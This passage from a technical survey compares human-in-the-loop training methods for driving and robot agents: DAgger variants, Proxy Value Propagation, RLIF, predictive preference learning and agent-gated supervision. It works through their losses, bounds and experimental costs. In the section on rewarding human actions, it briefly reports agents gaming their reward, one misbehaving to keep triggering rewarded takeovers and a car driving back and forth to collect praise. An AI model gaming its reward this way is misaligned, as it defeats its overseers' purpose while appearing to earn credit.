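4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

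If the kart drifts to the edge of the track in step 2, the expert's steering there goes into the data. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

The bound improves too. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Under the theorem's assumptions, DAgger finds a policy with

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + uTε + a constant

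where ε now measures errors in the states the learner visits. With u = 20 and one error per million steps, uTε is about 0.5 on the 40 km trip. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the trip even for an expert, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

The bound also assumes that some policy of the chosen type can copy the expert well in all these states. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cautions that such bounds don't guarantee good performance from a finite amount of data. Ross and colleagues give a version for finite data, but the number of rounds it requires grows with u²T². They expect a finer analysis could reduce this number.

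### Letting the person decide when to take over

DAgger is awkward with a human expert because the person has to show how they would steer while the policy controls the car, so they never feel the effect of their own steering. Some versions use a weighted coin toss at each step to decide whether the car gets the person's action or the policy's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this switching feels like a delay in the controls and makes people overcorrect, much as pilots can make an aircraft oscillate by overcorrecting. The labels then no longer show how the person normally drives.

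In HG-DAgger, the human-gated version by Kelly and colleagues, a person watches the policy drive, takes over when the car enters a state they consider unsafe, and then hands control back. Only the recovery goes into the training data. The researchers tested this on a real car weaving between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. In a short test, the cloned policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle, the DAgger policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The researchers warn that they had too little data from the car for statistical confidence, but HG-DAgger also did better in their simulations.

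Copying recoveries doesn't always work well. Peng and colleagues ran HG-DAgger as a baseline in two driving simulators. It completed 47% of trips in CARLA, compared with 20% for behaviour cloning, but under 5% in MetaDrive, where behaviour cloning completed 7%.

The robot can also signal for a person to take over. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, which does this when several copies of the policy output conflicting actions or when the estimated chance of finishing the task is low. The person can then watch less, but safety depends on the robot's estimate of its own competence. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) finds that the timing of such takeovers affects how useful the resulting data is.

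### What a takeover tells the learner

A takeover gives the learner the person's action as a good example and the action they overruled as a bad one. The timing of the takeover also suggests that something had just gone wrong.

HG-DAgger trains its policy only on the human's good actions. Kelly and colleagues used when the human took over separately, to set a threshold for doubt. They trained several networks together, recorded how much the networks disagreed at each takeover, and set the threshold to the average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the finished policy crashed 12 times as often per metre when it started from states above this threshold as from states below it.

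HG-DAgger also discards every step on which the person let the agent drive, and these make up most steps when training is going well. Peng and colleagues' Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) uses both those steps and the agent's actions that the person overruled.

### Proxy Value Propagation, step by step

PVP modifies an ordinary algorithm that learns Q values. At each step, the policy proposes an action a_n, where n stands for novice. If the person does nothing, the car carries out a_n, and the program stores the state, the action and the next state, but no reward, in a "novice buffer". If the person presses a button and takes over, the car carries out the human action a_h instead. The program then stores the state, both actions and the next state in a "human buffer", again without a reward.

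The program fits the Q values with two losses. The first applies to the human buffer and pulls the human action's value towards +1 and the overruled action's towards −1:

label loss = [Q(s, a_h) − 1]² + [Q(s, a_n) + 1]²

The second is the usual TD loss without the reward term, and applies to every step in both buffers:

TD loss = [Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)]²

The temporal-difference loss is smallest when Q(s, a) = γ max Q(s′, a′), so an action is worth slightly less than the best action in the next state. The policy then picks the action with the highest Q value. In driving, steering can take infinitely many values, so a second network learns to output the best one.

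Without the labels, the agent would learn nothing from the TD loss, because setting every Q value to 0 satisfies the equation (0 = 0.99 × 0) and makes the loss zero. Zero is also the only bounded solution if the equation holds for every action in every state. If the value furthest from zero were 0.5, for example, it would have to equal 0.99 times another value of about 0.505, which is further from zero. An ordinary reward rules out the all-zero solution by adding r at each step. In PVP, the labels rule it out by fixing some of the values at +1 and −1.

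Suppose the car drifts towards a parked van for two steps, and on the third the person takes over and steers left. With γ = 0.99, the values are:

| Step | Action | Source of the value | Q value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car keeps drifting | 0.99 × 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 2 | The car keeps drifting | 0.99 × 1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | The person steers left | label | 1 |
| 3 | The car would have gone straight on | label | −1 |

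If the car reaches step 3 again, it will steer left by itself. The label also affects much earlier actions, since 0.99 to the 69th power is about 0.5. At ten steps a second, an action seven seconds before the takeover still gets about half the value.

The two drifting steps receive high values even though they led to the takeover. The maximum in the TD equation selects the best action at step 3, so the −1 has no effect on earlier steps. A −1 spreads back only from a state in which every action has a negative value. PVP in effect treats a state as good if the learner has learned a good action there. This makes sense if the car can always recover by doing what the person did, but it does little to teach the car to avoid drifting.

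The table also leaves out a conflict between the losses. The TD loss covers the steps that the person drives. If the best value in the state after the takeover is 0, the label pulls the human action's value towards 1 while the TD loss pulls it towards 0, and with equal weights the value settles at 0.5.

The size of the labels matters less than one might expect. With no reward in the TD equation, labels of +10 and −10 would simply multiply all the values by ten, and the best action in each state would stay the same. But the labels do need to be fixed targets. Multiplied out, the label loss is

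Q(s, a_h)² + Q(s, a_n)² + 2[Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)] + 2

The bracketed term favors a wider gap between the values of the two actions, and the squared terms keep both values small. Without the squared terms, the values of a few extreme human actions, such as pushing a gamepad stick to its limit, could keep growing.

Takeovers become rare as the car improves, so each training batch draws half its steps from each buffer. Otherwise, demonstrations of brief but essential actions get too little weight in training. With an earlier method, for example, the car sometimes failed to learn to pull away at the start of a trip, no matter how often the person demonstrated it. The policy also acts without randomness, because people found it exhausting to supervise a car that jittered.

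### Why not pay the agent for human actions?

Peng and colleagues explain that ordinary RL cannot apply the −1 in a more obvious design, which would give a reward of +1 for the human action and −1 for the overruled one. The TD update requires the state that followed the action, and the car never carried out the overruled action. Carrying it out to observe that state could mean hitting the van.

That leaves only the +1 reward. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers found that the policy learned nothing useful, however much the person intervened. They report that the agent always misbehaved, so the person always took control and the agent kept receiving the reward.

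With γ = 0.99, a 20-step takeover earns about 18 points and a permanent one earns 100, while a car that drives perfectly by itself earns 0. The reward depends on who is driving, so it stops once the car has learned the person's behaviour and the person lets go. This problem is similar to that of the car that drove back and forth to collect praise.

PVP avoids this because its labels are target values that don't accumulate over time. A human action is worth about 1 however long the takeover lasts, and the car can get that value by choosing the action itself. The action that provoked the takeover has a target of −1, so it is the worst choice in that state.

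A positive reward for human actions can work if it doesn't spread to other steps. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) adds a bonus to the steps a person controls, alongside a success reward. With a single set of Q values, TD learning carried the bonus back to the steps where the robot was failing. In a toy grid, the values rose in every square the agent had visited, and it got stuck before reaching the goal.

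They solve this by learning two sets of Q values. The first never includes the bonus. The second adds the bonus to the current step but takes its estimate of the next step from the first set, so the bonus can't spread to earlier steps. In simulated robot tasks, success stayed stable when the researchers varied the bonus by a factor of 50, whereas with a single set it fell as the bonus grew. PVP's high values similarly spread back to failing steps, as the van example shows, but they can't add up to more than the label.

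### Which parts of PVP matter

Peng and colleagues removed or changed one part of PVP at a time and trained new agents with real people. The table gives the share of test trips on which the car reached its destination.

| Version | MetaDrive | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Without TD learning | 0.22 | not reported |
| With the simulator's reward added | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Without balanced batches | not reported | 0.33 |
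| Without the novice buffer | not reported | 0.33 |
| Without the squares in the label loss | not reported | 0.27 |
| With a randomised policy | not reported | 0.20 |

TD learning makes the largest difference in MetaDrive. Without it, the labels set the values only in states where someone took over, and the values elsewhere depend on how the network generalizes. The novice buffer also matters because it holds the steps that the car drove alone, which connect distant states to the takeovers.

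The figures for the full method are averages over several runs, but each changed version appears to have been run only once. Chance might therefore explain a fall from 0.86 to 0.76, though it is unlikely to explain one from 0.86 to 0.22. Peng and colleagues also reported results for the best policy saved during each run, which probably makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

Adding the reward therefore didn't help in these tests, but the tests don't show that it does harm. In MetaDrive, the version with the reward averaged slightly fewer crashes per test trip (0.77 against 0.90). Peng and colleagues suggest that the simulator's reward may not match what people want. The reward's scale could also explain the result. At 60 km/h, the reward is nearly 2 points per step, which with γ = 0.99 adds up to Q values of more than 150. If the researchers added it unscaled, labels of +1 and −1 would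 have little effect.

### Adding imitation: PVP4Real

In PVP, the person's actions affect the policy only through the Q values. If the network overestimates the value of some action that nobody has tried, the policy will choose it. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, therefore add behaviour cloning. Their method, PVP4Real, trains the policy to minimise

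policy loss = −Q(s, a) − log π(a_h | s)

where a is the policy's own action and the second term applies only during takeovers. The first term favours actions with high values, and the second keeps the policy close to what the person did.

An older method, Expert Intervention Learning, also imitates the agent's own actions when the person doesn't intervene. But some of those actions lead to a takeover a moment later, so an engineer has to choose how many steps to exclude before each takeover. PVP4Real handles these steps with TD learning, which doesn't require choosing that number.

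The researchers trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot in the real world, with no reward and no earlier training. The two tasks were to move forward without hitting anything, including people who suddenly stepped in front of the robot, and to follow a person at a distance.

Their comparison with PVP used MetaDrive with a trained program as the expert, and the reported advantage is that the expert intervened less. This result is weaker than it sounds because the program took over whenever it would have been very unlikely to choose the agent's action itself. An agent that imitates the expert more closely therefore gets fewer takeovers almost by definition, whether or not it drives better.

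### Applying one takeover to several future states

A car about to make a mistake will often repeat it on the next few steps, and with HG-DAgger the person has to correct each one. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) try to learn more from each correction.

Once a second, the program predicts where the car will go if it repeats its current action for ten steps, and draws the path on the screen. If the path ends in a crash, the person takes over before the car gets there. The program then assumes that the person's action would also be better than the car's in the first L predicted states. With L = 4, one takeover produces comparisons for the current state and four predicted states that the car never visits.

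The policy learns from each comparison through the loss

preference loss = −log σ( β log π(a_h | s̃) − β log π(a_n | s̃) )

where s̃ is a predicted state. This is the DPO loss without the reference policy. The program adds the behaviour cloning loss on the person's actual driving.

The assumption gets worse the further ahead it reaches. A gentle turn to the left may clear the van if it starts now. At 60 km/h, the car is about 7 m closer after 0.4 seconds and 17 m closer after a full second, and by then the person might brake hard instead. Cai and colleagues express this trade-off in a bound:

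return of the human policy − return of the learned policy = O( √(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist )

The term δ_dist measures how far the states in the comparisons differ from those the agent visits on its own. A longer horizon L reduces δ_dist because the comparisons cover more of the states ahead. The term δ_pref measures how far the reused comparisons differ from what the person would have chosen in those states, and it grows with L. The last term, ε, is the error left over from training.

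The bound explains why an intermediate L should work best, but it can't be used to calculate the best value because its big-O constants are unknown. Cai and colleagues found the value by experiment. In MetaDrive, success peaked at L = 4, or 0.4 seconds, and for a robot fitting a ring over a peg they used L = 6.

With a real person supervising, the method reached 76% success in MetaDrive, compared with 46% for PVP after equally short training. (PVP's 86% came from training four times as long.) Tests with a simulated expert suggest where the gain comes from:

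| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.81 |
| Behaviour cloning loss only | 0.42 |
| Preference loss only | 0.04 |
| Human actions replaced with random ones in the comparisons | 0.45 |
| Overruled actions replaced with random ones in the comparisons | 0.38 |
| Human actions simply copied in the predicted states | 0.36 |

Copying the human action in the predicted states did slightly worse than not using those states. This fits with the human action being better there than what the car was about to do, but not quite right. Using the preference loss alone failed almost completely, because that loss depends only on the relative probability of two actions, so the policy can drift towards a third.

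The method needs a way to predict the future. In most of these tests, the researchers used the simulator itself, which isn't available in real traffic. A simple formula that predicts the car's own motion and treats all other vehicles as stationary did nearly as well (0.78). Ignoring other vehicles' movement for less than half a second is usually harmless in a simulator, but Cai and colleagues haven't tried the method on a physical robot.

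### Treating the takeover as a penalty

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) learns from when people take over, without assuming that their corrections are good. Someone who slams on the brakes just before a collision has correctly noticed a problem, but it would be better to keep a safe distance than to copy the braking. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, every other step gets 0, and an ordinary RL algorithm maximises the return. The algorithm also trains on the person's own actions, but treats them like any other experience.

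In the van example, PVP gives the second drifting step a value of 0.99 because it leads to a state with a known good action, while RLIF gives it −1 because it led to a takeover. If some other action on that step would have avoided the takeover, the car learns to prefer that action. If no action would have, the penalty spreads back to the first drifting step, which gets −0.99. So RLIF can teach the car not to drift towards the van at all, whereas PVP mainly teaches it how to steer away.

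RLIF may still penalize the wrong step. People take a few tenths of a second to react, so the mistake may have come several steps earlier, and the algorithm has to infer which step was at fault from many takeovers. Discounting also gives the policy an incentive to postpone takeovers. With γ = 0.99, a takeover 100 steps away lowers the return by only 0.37.

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with simulated experts of varying skill on tasks such as turning a pen in a robot hand and making a two-legged robot walk. In the next table, 100 is the score of a very good policy.

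| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |

With a poor expert, HG-DAgger copies poor actions. On the pen task, it scored below the 54 that plain behaviour cloning achieved from the starting data. RLIF did far better than its experts. The timing of takeovers explains much of this, since results were much worse when the weak experts took over at random. With the best walking expert, however, random takeovers worked almost as well as sensibly timed ones, so most of the benefit there must have come from something else, perhaps the expert's actions in the data.

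The simulated experts were also unusual people. They could be clumsy, but they decided when to take over by consulting a separate set of Q values, which could be much better than their own driving. When the researchers made these values less accurate, RLIF's performance fell. Their bound makes the same point. Let V* be the best possible return, V_exp the return of the expert's own actions, and V_ref the return of the policy behind the expert's judgement. Apart from an error term that both methods share,

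DAgger's shortfall ≤ V* − V_exp

RLIF's shortfall ≤ the smaller of V* − V_exp and V* − V_ref

RLIF is therefore limited by the person's skill or judgement, whichever is better, while DAgger is limited by skill alone. The proof assumes that the person's decisions to take over follow their judgement fairly reliably, and that the expert's own behaviour would never trigger a takeover.

Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in every test and to unfold a cloth in 95% of tests. This shows that human timing can be good enough, at least for one experienced operator.

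*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies an expert who can only press an emergency stop, without showing the agent a correction. Its analysis assumes that the agent's initial policy already reflects some useful knowledge of the task. RLIF's experiments also began with a small set of earlier data. An agent with no knowledge of the task would trigger the stop almost everywhere and learn little from the stops about what to do instead.

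### What these methods assume about the person

The methods use different parts of the same takeover, so they depend on different things going right:

| Method | Human action | Overruled action | Steps left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | copied | ignored | discarded |
| PVP | value of +1 | value of −1 | TD learning spreads values through them |
| PVP4Real | value of +1, and copied | value of −1 | TD learning spreads values through them |
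| Predictive Preference Learning | copied, and preferred in predicted states | rejected in predicted states | not used |
| RLIF | ordinary experience | not used, but the step before it gets −1 | reward of 0 |

All of these methods except RLIF need a person who can do the task and give good corrections. Peng and colleagues say that PVP doesn't apply where people can't demonstrate the task, and that poor demonstrations damage learning. Cai and colleagues assume that the expert always knows the best correction, which is a strong assumption. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that eight people correcting simulated robots often chose suboptimal actions. *GAINS* (2026) describes a method designed for inconsistent corrections, though it also uses a sparse reward.

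RLIF requires less skill at the controls but at least as much attention. If the person looks away while the car runs a red light, that step gets a reward of 0, the highest possible. PVP rewards missed mistakes less directly. Peng and colleagues interpret the absence of a takeover as approval, but those steps get a value based on where they lead rather than a label of +1. Running the light therefore gets a high value if it leads towards states where the person once demonstrated a good action.

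People may also leave an action uncorrected because they are tired, slow to react or curious to see what happens. *MILE* (2025) points out that earlier methods that learn from uncorrected actions don't model why the expert chose not to intervene, and proposes a model of that choice.

Peng and colleagues put numbers to two of these assumptions in a bound on how often the person and the car together do something the person doesn't want during training. Let κ be the share of steps on which the car does something undesired and the person fails to step in, e the rate at which the person's own actions are undesired, and ψ the share of steps that the person controls. Then

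discounted number of undesired actions ≤ (κ + eψ) / (1 − γ)

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the person misses an undesired action on 1% of steps, controls the car on 37% of steps, as in one of the MetaDrive experiments, and errs on 2% of the steps they control. The bound is then (0.01 + 0.0074) × 100, or about 1.7. More than half of this comes from the missed actions, so in this example the person would lower the bound more by paying closer attention than by driving better.

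Using the product eψ assumes the person is equally reliable in every state, but people take over mostly in emergencies, when they are presumably more likely to make mistakes. The bound also applies only while the person is in the car, not when the finished policy drives alone.

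## What human input costs

Suppose the car makes one 40 km training trip, and a safety driver steers for 4 of the 40 minutes. The trip uses 24,000 environment steps, one for each action the car carries out, whoever chose it. The driver chooses the action on 2,400 of these, which are called human steps. The trip also takes 40 minutes of the driver's attention, because the driver has to watch for the other 36 minutes to know when to take over. The car may also hit something during the trip. Training from labels likewise requires environment steps and human attention and risks collisions, but the person provides labels instead of human steps.

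Researchers often report one of these costs as if it covered the others. Peng and colleagues measure human effort by the number of steps in which a person controls the agent, so an hour of watching that includes 20 minutes of steering counts as 20 minutes. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, by Xue, An and Yan, also counts the time spent watching, and by that count Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) needs a person at every step.

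Writing a reward by hand takes an engineer's time instead of a supervisor's. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, call reward engineering difficult and time-consuming but don't report how many hours it takes. Peng and colleagues compared PVP with a reward that came with the simulator, so their figures leave out the time spent designing it. Booth and colleagues gave each participant an hour to design a reward, but they chose that limit themselves, and nobody in their study supplied labels or takeovers for comparison. None of these studies compared the engineer's hours with the supervisor's.

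Which approach takes less human time would also depend on how often the engineer trains. A finished reward can be reused without any more human time, while a supervised run takes a person's time again whenever the engineer changes a setting. If writing a reward took 40 hours and supervising a run took one hour, the reward would take less time overall after 40 runs.

### An hour of supervised driving

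Peng and colleagues trained cars in MetaDrive with PVP and with ordinary RL on the simulator's reward. In the table, SAC and TD3 are standard RL algorithms, PVP is a modified TD3, and Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) is another method that copies people's takeovers.

| Method | Environment steps | Human steps | Training crashes | Crashes per 1,000 steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
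| SAC | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2,760 | 2.8 | 82% |
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,740 | 1.7 | 70% |
| Behaviour cloning | 30,000 | 30,000 | 39 | 1.3 | 7% |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 56 | 1.1 | 4.5% |
| IWR | 45,000 | 35,800 | 52 | 1.2 | 47% |
| PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 1.9 | 86% |

PVP needed one twenty-fifth as many environment steps as SAC and TD3. With a gamepad, 37,000 steps took about an hour, or roughly ten steps a second. At that rate, a million steps would take 27 hours. That much time would matter a great deal on a road but matters little in a simulator, which can run faster than real time with nobody watching.

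The difference in success is less clear. SAC's result had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points between runs, so PVP's four-point lead over it is weak evidence that PVP succeeds more often. Its 16-point lead over TD3 is larger than the spread of either method's results.

PVP and TD3 crashed about equally often per training step. PVP had fewer crashes in total (77, against TD3's 1,740) because its training was shorter, and the supervisor doesn't seem to have made each step much safer. This comparison is rough, since TD3's average includes the later part of a long run, when it presumably drove better. It would be fairer to compare PVP with TD3's first 40,000 steps.

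At ten steps a second, PVP's rate is about one crash every 50 seconds. The person who recorded the demonstrations crashed about every 75 seconds, so the simulator's traffic is much harder to drive in than normal traffic, or people drive less carefully in the simulator. After training, the PVP car also averaged 0.90 crashes per test trip, compared with 0.47 for TD3, though it completed more of its trips and so had more opportunities to crash.

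Peng and colleagues say that PVP takes the least human effort of the human-in-the-loop methods, which is true if effort is measured by the number of steps the human controls. But the supervisor had to watch all 40,000 steps, while recording the demonstrations for behaviour cloning took only 30,000. PVP therefore needs less steering than plain demonstration but more attention, and it produces a much better driver.

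The figures are less certain for two reasons. Peng and colleagues ran each RL algorithm five times but the human-in-the-loop methods fewer times, and they give no spread for HG-DAgger or IWR, which suggests they ran each of those once. The 40,000 steps also leave out the test drives needed to choose the best policy saved during each run. On a real road, someone would have to supervise those drives too.

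The human input also includes the supervisor's skill. Peng and colleagues recruited five students with driving licences and video-game experience, who each completed at least ten successful practice trips in every environment. The step counts don't include this practice. Xue and colleagues used students with little or no knowledge of MetaDrive, added random delays to the controls and sped up the simulation. Under these conditions, PVP reached 17% success after 20,000 steps. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, PVP reached 46% after 10,000 steps, of which 4,900 were human. Cai and colleagues' own method did better with 2,900 human steps, in 12 minutes.

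### Seven minutes on a real robot

The saving in environment steps matters more on a real robot than in simulation, because a real robot can't run faster than real time. Peng and colleagues trained their delivery robot and their four-legged robot with PVP4Real, the version of PVP that adds imitation. Each task took 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about seven minutes of supervision. Including hardware and computing delays, training took less than 15 minutes.

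They compared the result with behaviour cloning from about 2,000 steps of human demonstration. The table shows the delivery robot's success over 20 trials of each task in a corridor 20 m long and 2.5 m wide.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Drive down an empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Pass fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Pass a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stop for someone who steps in front | 60% | 100% |

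The cloned policy tended to get stuck in situations missing from its demonstrations, such as facing a wall. In the other task, a four-legged robot had to follow a person. The robot succeeded in every trial when trained with PVP4Real, but with a cloned policy it lost the person in all 20 trials that began with a sharp turn, which the demonstrations did not include.

Seven minutes is very little time to learn to drive from camera images, but the tasks were short, and when the robot had to follow a person, an existing vision system had already located the person in the image. A robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%, which would be far too high on a busy pavement. The 15 minutes don't include the time the researchers spent building the control and training systems.

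### What the work is like

After the driving experiments, Peng and colleagues asked their five participants to rate each method from 1 to 5 on compliance, performance and stress. Compliance meant how well the agent did what the person intended, and performance meant how well it learned the task. Stress was scored in reverse, so a higher score means a more relaxed supervisor. HACO is an earlier method by some of the same researchers.

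| Method | Compliance | Performance | Stress (higher is calmer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| IWR | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| HACO | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| PVP | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

PVP did best on all three scales, though with five people its lead over IWR on stress is too small to mean anything.

Jitter probably explains much of HACO's poor stress score. Its policy picks actions partly at random, so the car wobbles. The supervisor has the tiring job of deciding, several times a second, whether a twitch of the wheel is noise that will correct itself or the start of a swerve. When Peng and colleagues gave PVP a random policy too, participants said that the car oscillated and that they struggled to react when it suddenly veered towards the roadside. They also had to steer more, because the random version needed 12,300 human steps in the CARLA simulator instead of 6,600, and it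 still learned much less.

Both research groups treated attention as limited. Peng and colleagues limited each experiment to an hour, Xue and colleagues limited theirs to 30 minutes, and both then gave participants at least three hours' rest. A team that followed Peng and colleagues' schedule would get two or three hours of supervision a day from each person.

### How many demonstrations copying needs

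The usual argument against replacing tiring supervision with more recorded demonstrations is the bound Ross and colleagues start from, in which copying errors can grow with the square of the task length, T. DAgger reduces this growth from T² to T when the expert can recover quickly from a mistake, but it needs the expert again during training.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that copying sometimes avoids the penalty. Let n be the number of demonstrated trips, d the logarithm of the number of policies the learner chooses from, and u, as before, the largest loss one mistake can cause if the expert then takes over. The last column ignores constant factors and uses the 40 km trip (T = 24,000) with n = 1,000, d = 10 and u = 20.

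| Method | Bound on the extra cost | Bad steps per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, older analysis | T²d/n | 5,760,000 |
| DAgger | uTd/n | 4,800 |
| Behaviour cloning, new analysis | Td/n | 240 |

The first figure is useless as a guarantee because the trip has only 24,000 steps. The older analysis multiplies a per-step error rate of about d/n by T².

The new analysis covers whole trips. Summed over a trip, the behaviour cloning loss, −log π, equals minus the logarithm of the probability of the entire sequence of actions. A policy that minimises this loss therefore makes complete recorded trips likely. The chance that it departs from the expert anywhere on a new trip is then about d/n, and a departure worsens the result by at most T, so only one factor of T remains.

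This result depends on several conditions:

- The expert always takes the same action in the same state.
- One of the policies the learner can choose matches the expert exactly.
- The policy applies the same rule throughout the trip. With a separate rule to learn for each step, the T² comes back.

Human drivers don't meet the first condition, because the same person will pass the same van at different distances on different days. Foster and colleagues prove that growth in proportion to T² can be unavoidable when the expert acts partly at random, although growth in proportion to T is again possible under a condition similar to quick recovery.

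The choice of loss may also explain part of the cloning baseline's failure in the PVP4Real experiments. The baseline minimised squared error, and Foster and colleagues point out that the older error rate can't be improved in general for that loss. The loss is unlikely to explain the whole failure, though, since 2,000 steps is very little data under any analysis.

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using experts trained by RL. The performance gap between the learner and the expert didn't grow as the runs got longer. They also prove that asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, as DAgger does, can't improve on this kind of copying without further assumptions about the policies. They still expect DAgger to have real advantages in practice, and say that existing theory is too coarse to explain them.

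A long task is therefore not enough reason to use live supervision. But demonstrations still take a lot of human time under the new bound. The 1,000 trips in the example would take 667 hours to drive, and d = 10 allows only about 22,000 candidate policies, far fewer than a neural network can represent.

### Counting labels

Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game and 700 for each robot task. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so the labeling took roughly five to eight hours per game and less than one hour per robot task. Muslimani and Taylor needed only 40 comparisons to teach a simple task, swinging up a pendulum, and 48 to teach another, swinging up a pole on a cart.

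The numbers are smaller because Muslimani and Taylor picked tasks that a few comparisons were enough to solve. The sessions still lasted between an hour and an hour and a half. Each participant taught two agents and gave 80 or 96 labels in total, which would take at most eight minutes at five seconds each. The rest of the session presumably went on instructions and waiting for the agents to train. The 900 comparisons for Christiano and colleagues' backflip took less time than one of these sessions, so the number of labels is a poor guide to how long a person has to sit at the screen.

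Muslimani and Taylor's method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), saves labels by using bad behaviour that nobody has to watch:

1. A policy that acts at random collects 50,000 steps.
2. A program labels every one of these steps with the lowest possible reward.
3. The reward model trains on these labels, and the agent learns from the same data.
4. The agent acts for a while with its changed policy, and only then does a person start comparing clips.

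Without this preparation, a person would use their first comparisons to teach the reward model that flailing is bad. In tests with simulated teachers, SDP significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 combinations of task and algorithm and never made it significantly worse. In the study with 16 real participants, the algorithm also did better with SDP than without it. When a simulated teacher gave numerical ratings instead of comparisons, as few as 60 were enough to match an agent trained on the true reward.

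SDP needs extra environment steps to achieve these savings. A simulator can run 50,000 random steps with little effort, but a real car would have to steer at random for 83 minutes. Cutting the data to 5,000 steps made the results worse. Data from a half-trained agent on a related task also worked, and would be less dangerous to collect. Someone also has to know the lowest possible reward, and the data must contain only bad actions, because SDP assigns that reward to every action in it.

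### Letting a program call for help

Another way to save the person's attention is to let a program decide when they are needed. Xue and colleagues' method, Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy (AGSA), trains a second agent, called the gating agent. It learns one value for calling the person and another for leaving the learner in control, then picks the option with the higher value.

When the gating agent calls, the person drives for a fixed number of steps, then labels whether the call was justified and whether this stretch of driving was better than their previous one. The gating agent learns from both labels. The learner treats each call as a penalty, much as in RLIF, but doesn't train on the person's driving, so it can't learn to copy clumsy corrections.

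In the MetaDrive tests with inexperienced students, AGSA reached 40% success, against 17% for PVP and 19% for RLIF. AGSA involved people in 7,900 of the 20,000 steps instead of all of them, and training caused 51 safety violations, compared with 64 for PVP. Participants rated the concentration AGSA required at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for PVP. Peng and colleagues had found PVP the most relaxing method in their study, but the methods they compared it with also needed constant watching.

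With AGSA, the person no longer judges when to step in, so nobody is watching if the gating agent misses a danger. Participants said they felt less anxious, which Xue and colleagues attribute partly to no longer being directly responsible for safety violations, but that offers little reassurance if the danger is real. The saved steps also free up time only if the person can look away. A driver who is reading when asked to take over at 60 km/h needs a few seconds to understand the road, and the car travels 17 metres every second.

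*UniIntervene* (2026) also automates most of the corrections. It works with HIL-SERL, a method that trains robot arms with a task reward and human takeovers. The system estimates how close the robot is to finishing and intervenes when that estimate has not risen for a while. It then finds a similar past failure and steers the arm towards a good state that the robot reached after that failure. Across five tasks, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, while average success rose from 81% to 88%.

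The drawback is that training is no longer reward-free. HIL-SERL uses a task reward, and UniIntervene also needs a value function trained beforehand on successful and failed runs, plus a memory of earlier human interventions. The researchers say people are still needed for rare or dangerous failures.

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *UniIntervene++*, tested the system again on a partly different set of tasks. Human control was 18.8%, and the system and HIL-SERL both had a success rate of 83.7%. HIL-SERL's human share varied even more between the two papers. On wiping a whiteboard, it was 30.5% in the first and 63.1% in the second, with the same model of robot arm. The operators may have differed in how quickly they stepped in. Whatever the reason, intervention rates from different papers aren't safe to compare.

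The newer system cuts human control to 0.77% of steps and reaches 89.7% success. But automatic assistance controls most of the other steps early in training, and human and automatic help together account for 56% of steps overall. Much of the help comes from a program that plans the robot's movements from the estimated positions of the objects. Success fell to zero on both tasks where the researchers tried removing this program. So an engineer now supplies, in code, much of the help that the operator used to give by hand. The 0.77% also excludes time a person spends standing by to override the robot, which the system still requires for safety.

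### Simulated teachers

Because people are expensive and inconsistent, researchers often replace them with a program. For the PVP4Real simulations, Peng and colleagues used an expert trained for 20 million environment steps with PPO, an ordinary RL algorithm. The expert reached its destination on about 80% of trips. The learner then trained under its supervision for 40,000 steps. The comparison with ordinary RL includes only those 40,000 steps, not the 20 million used to train the expert.

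Including the expert's training would make the total about 500 times as large. It would probably also add many crashes, since PPO crashed about 24,000 times in one million steps in the earlier MetaDrive comparison. Cai and colleagues' simulated experts also took 20 million steps to train.

Using such an expert is a sensible way to compare human-in-the-loop methods with each other, because they all get the same teacher. It also let Peng and colleagues repeat each simulation eight times, which would have exhausted a human supervisor. But it can't show that learning from intervention takes fewer resources than ordinary RL, because the expert was itself trained with ordinary RL and could already do the driving.

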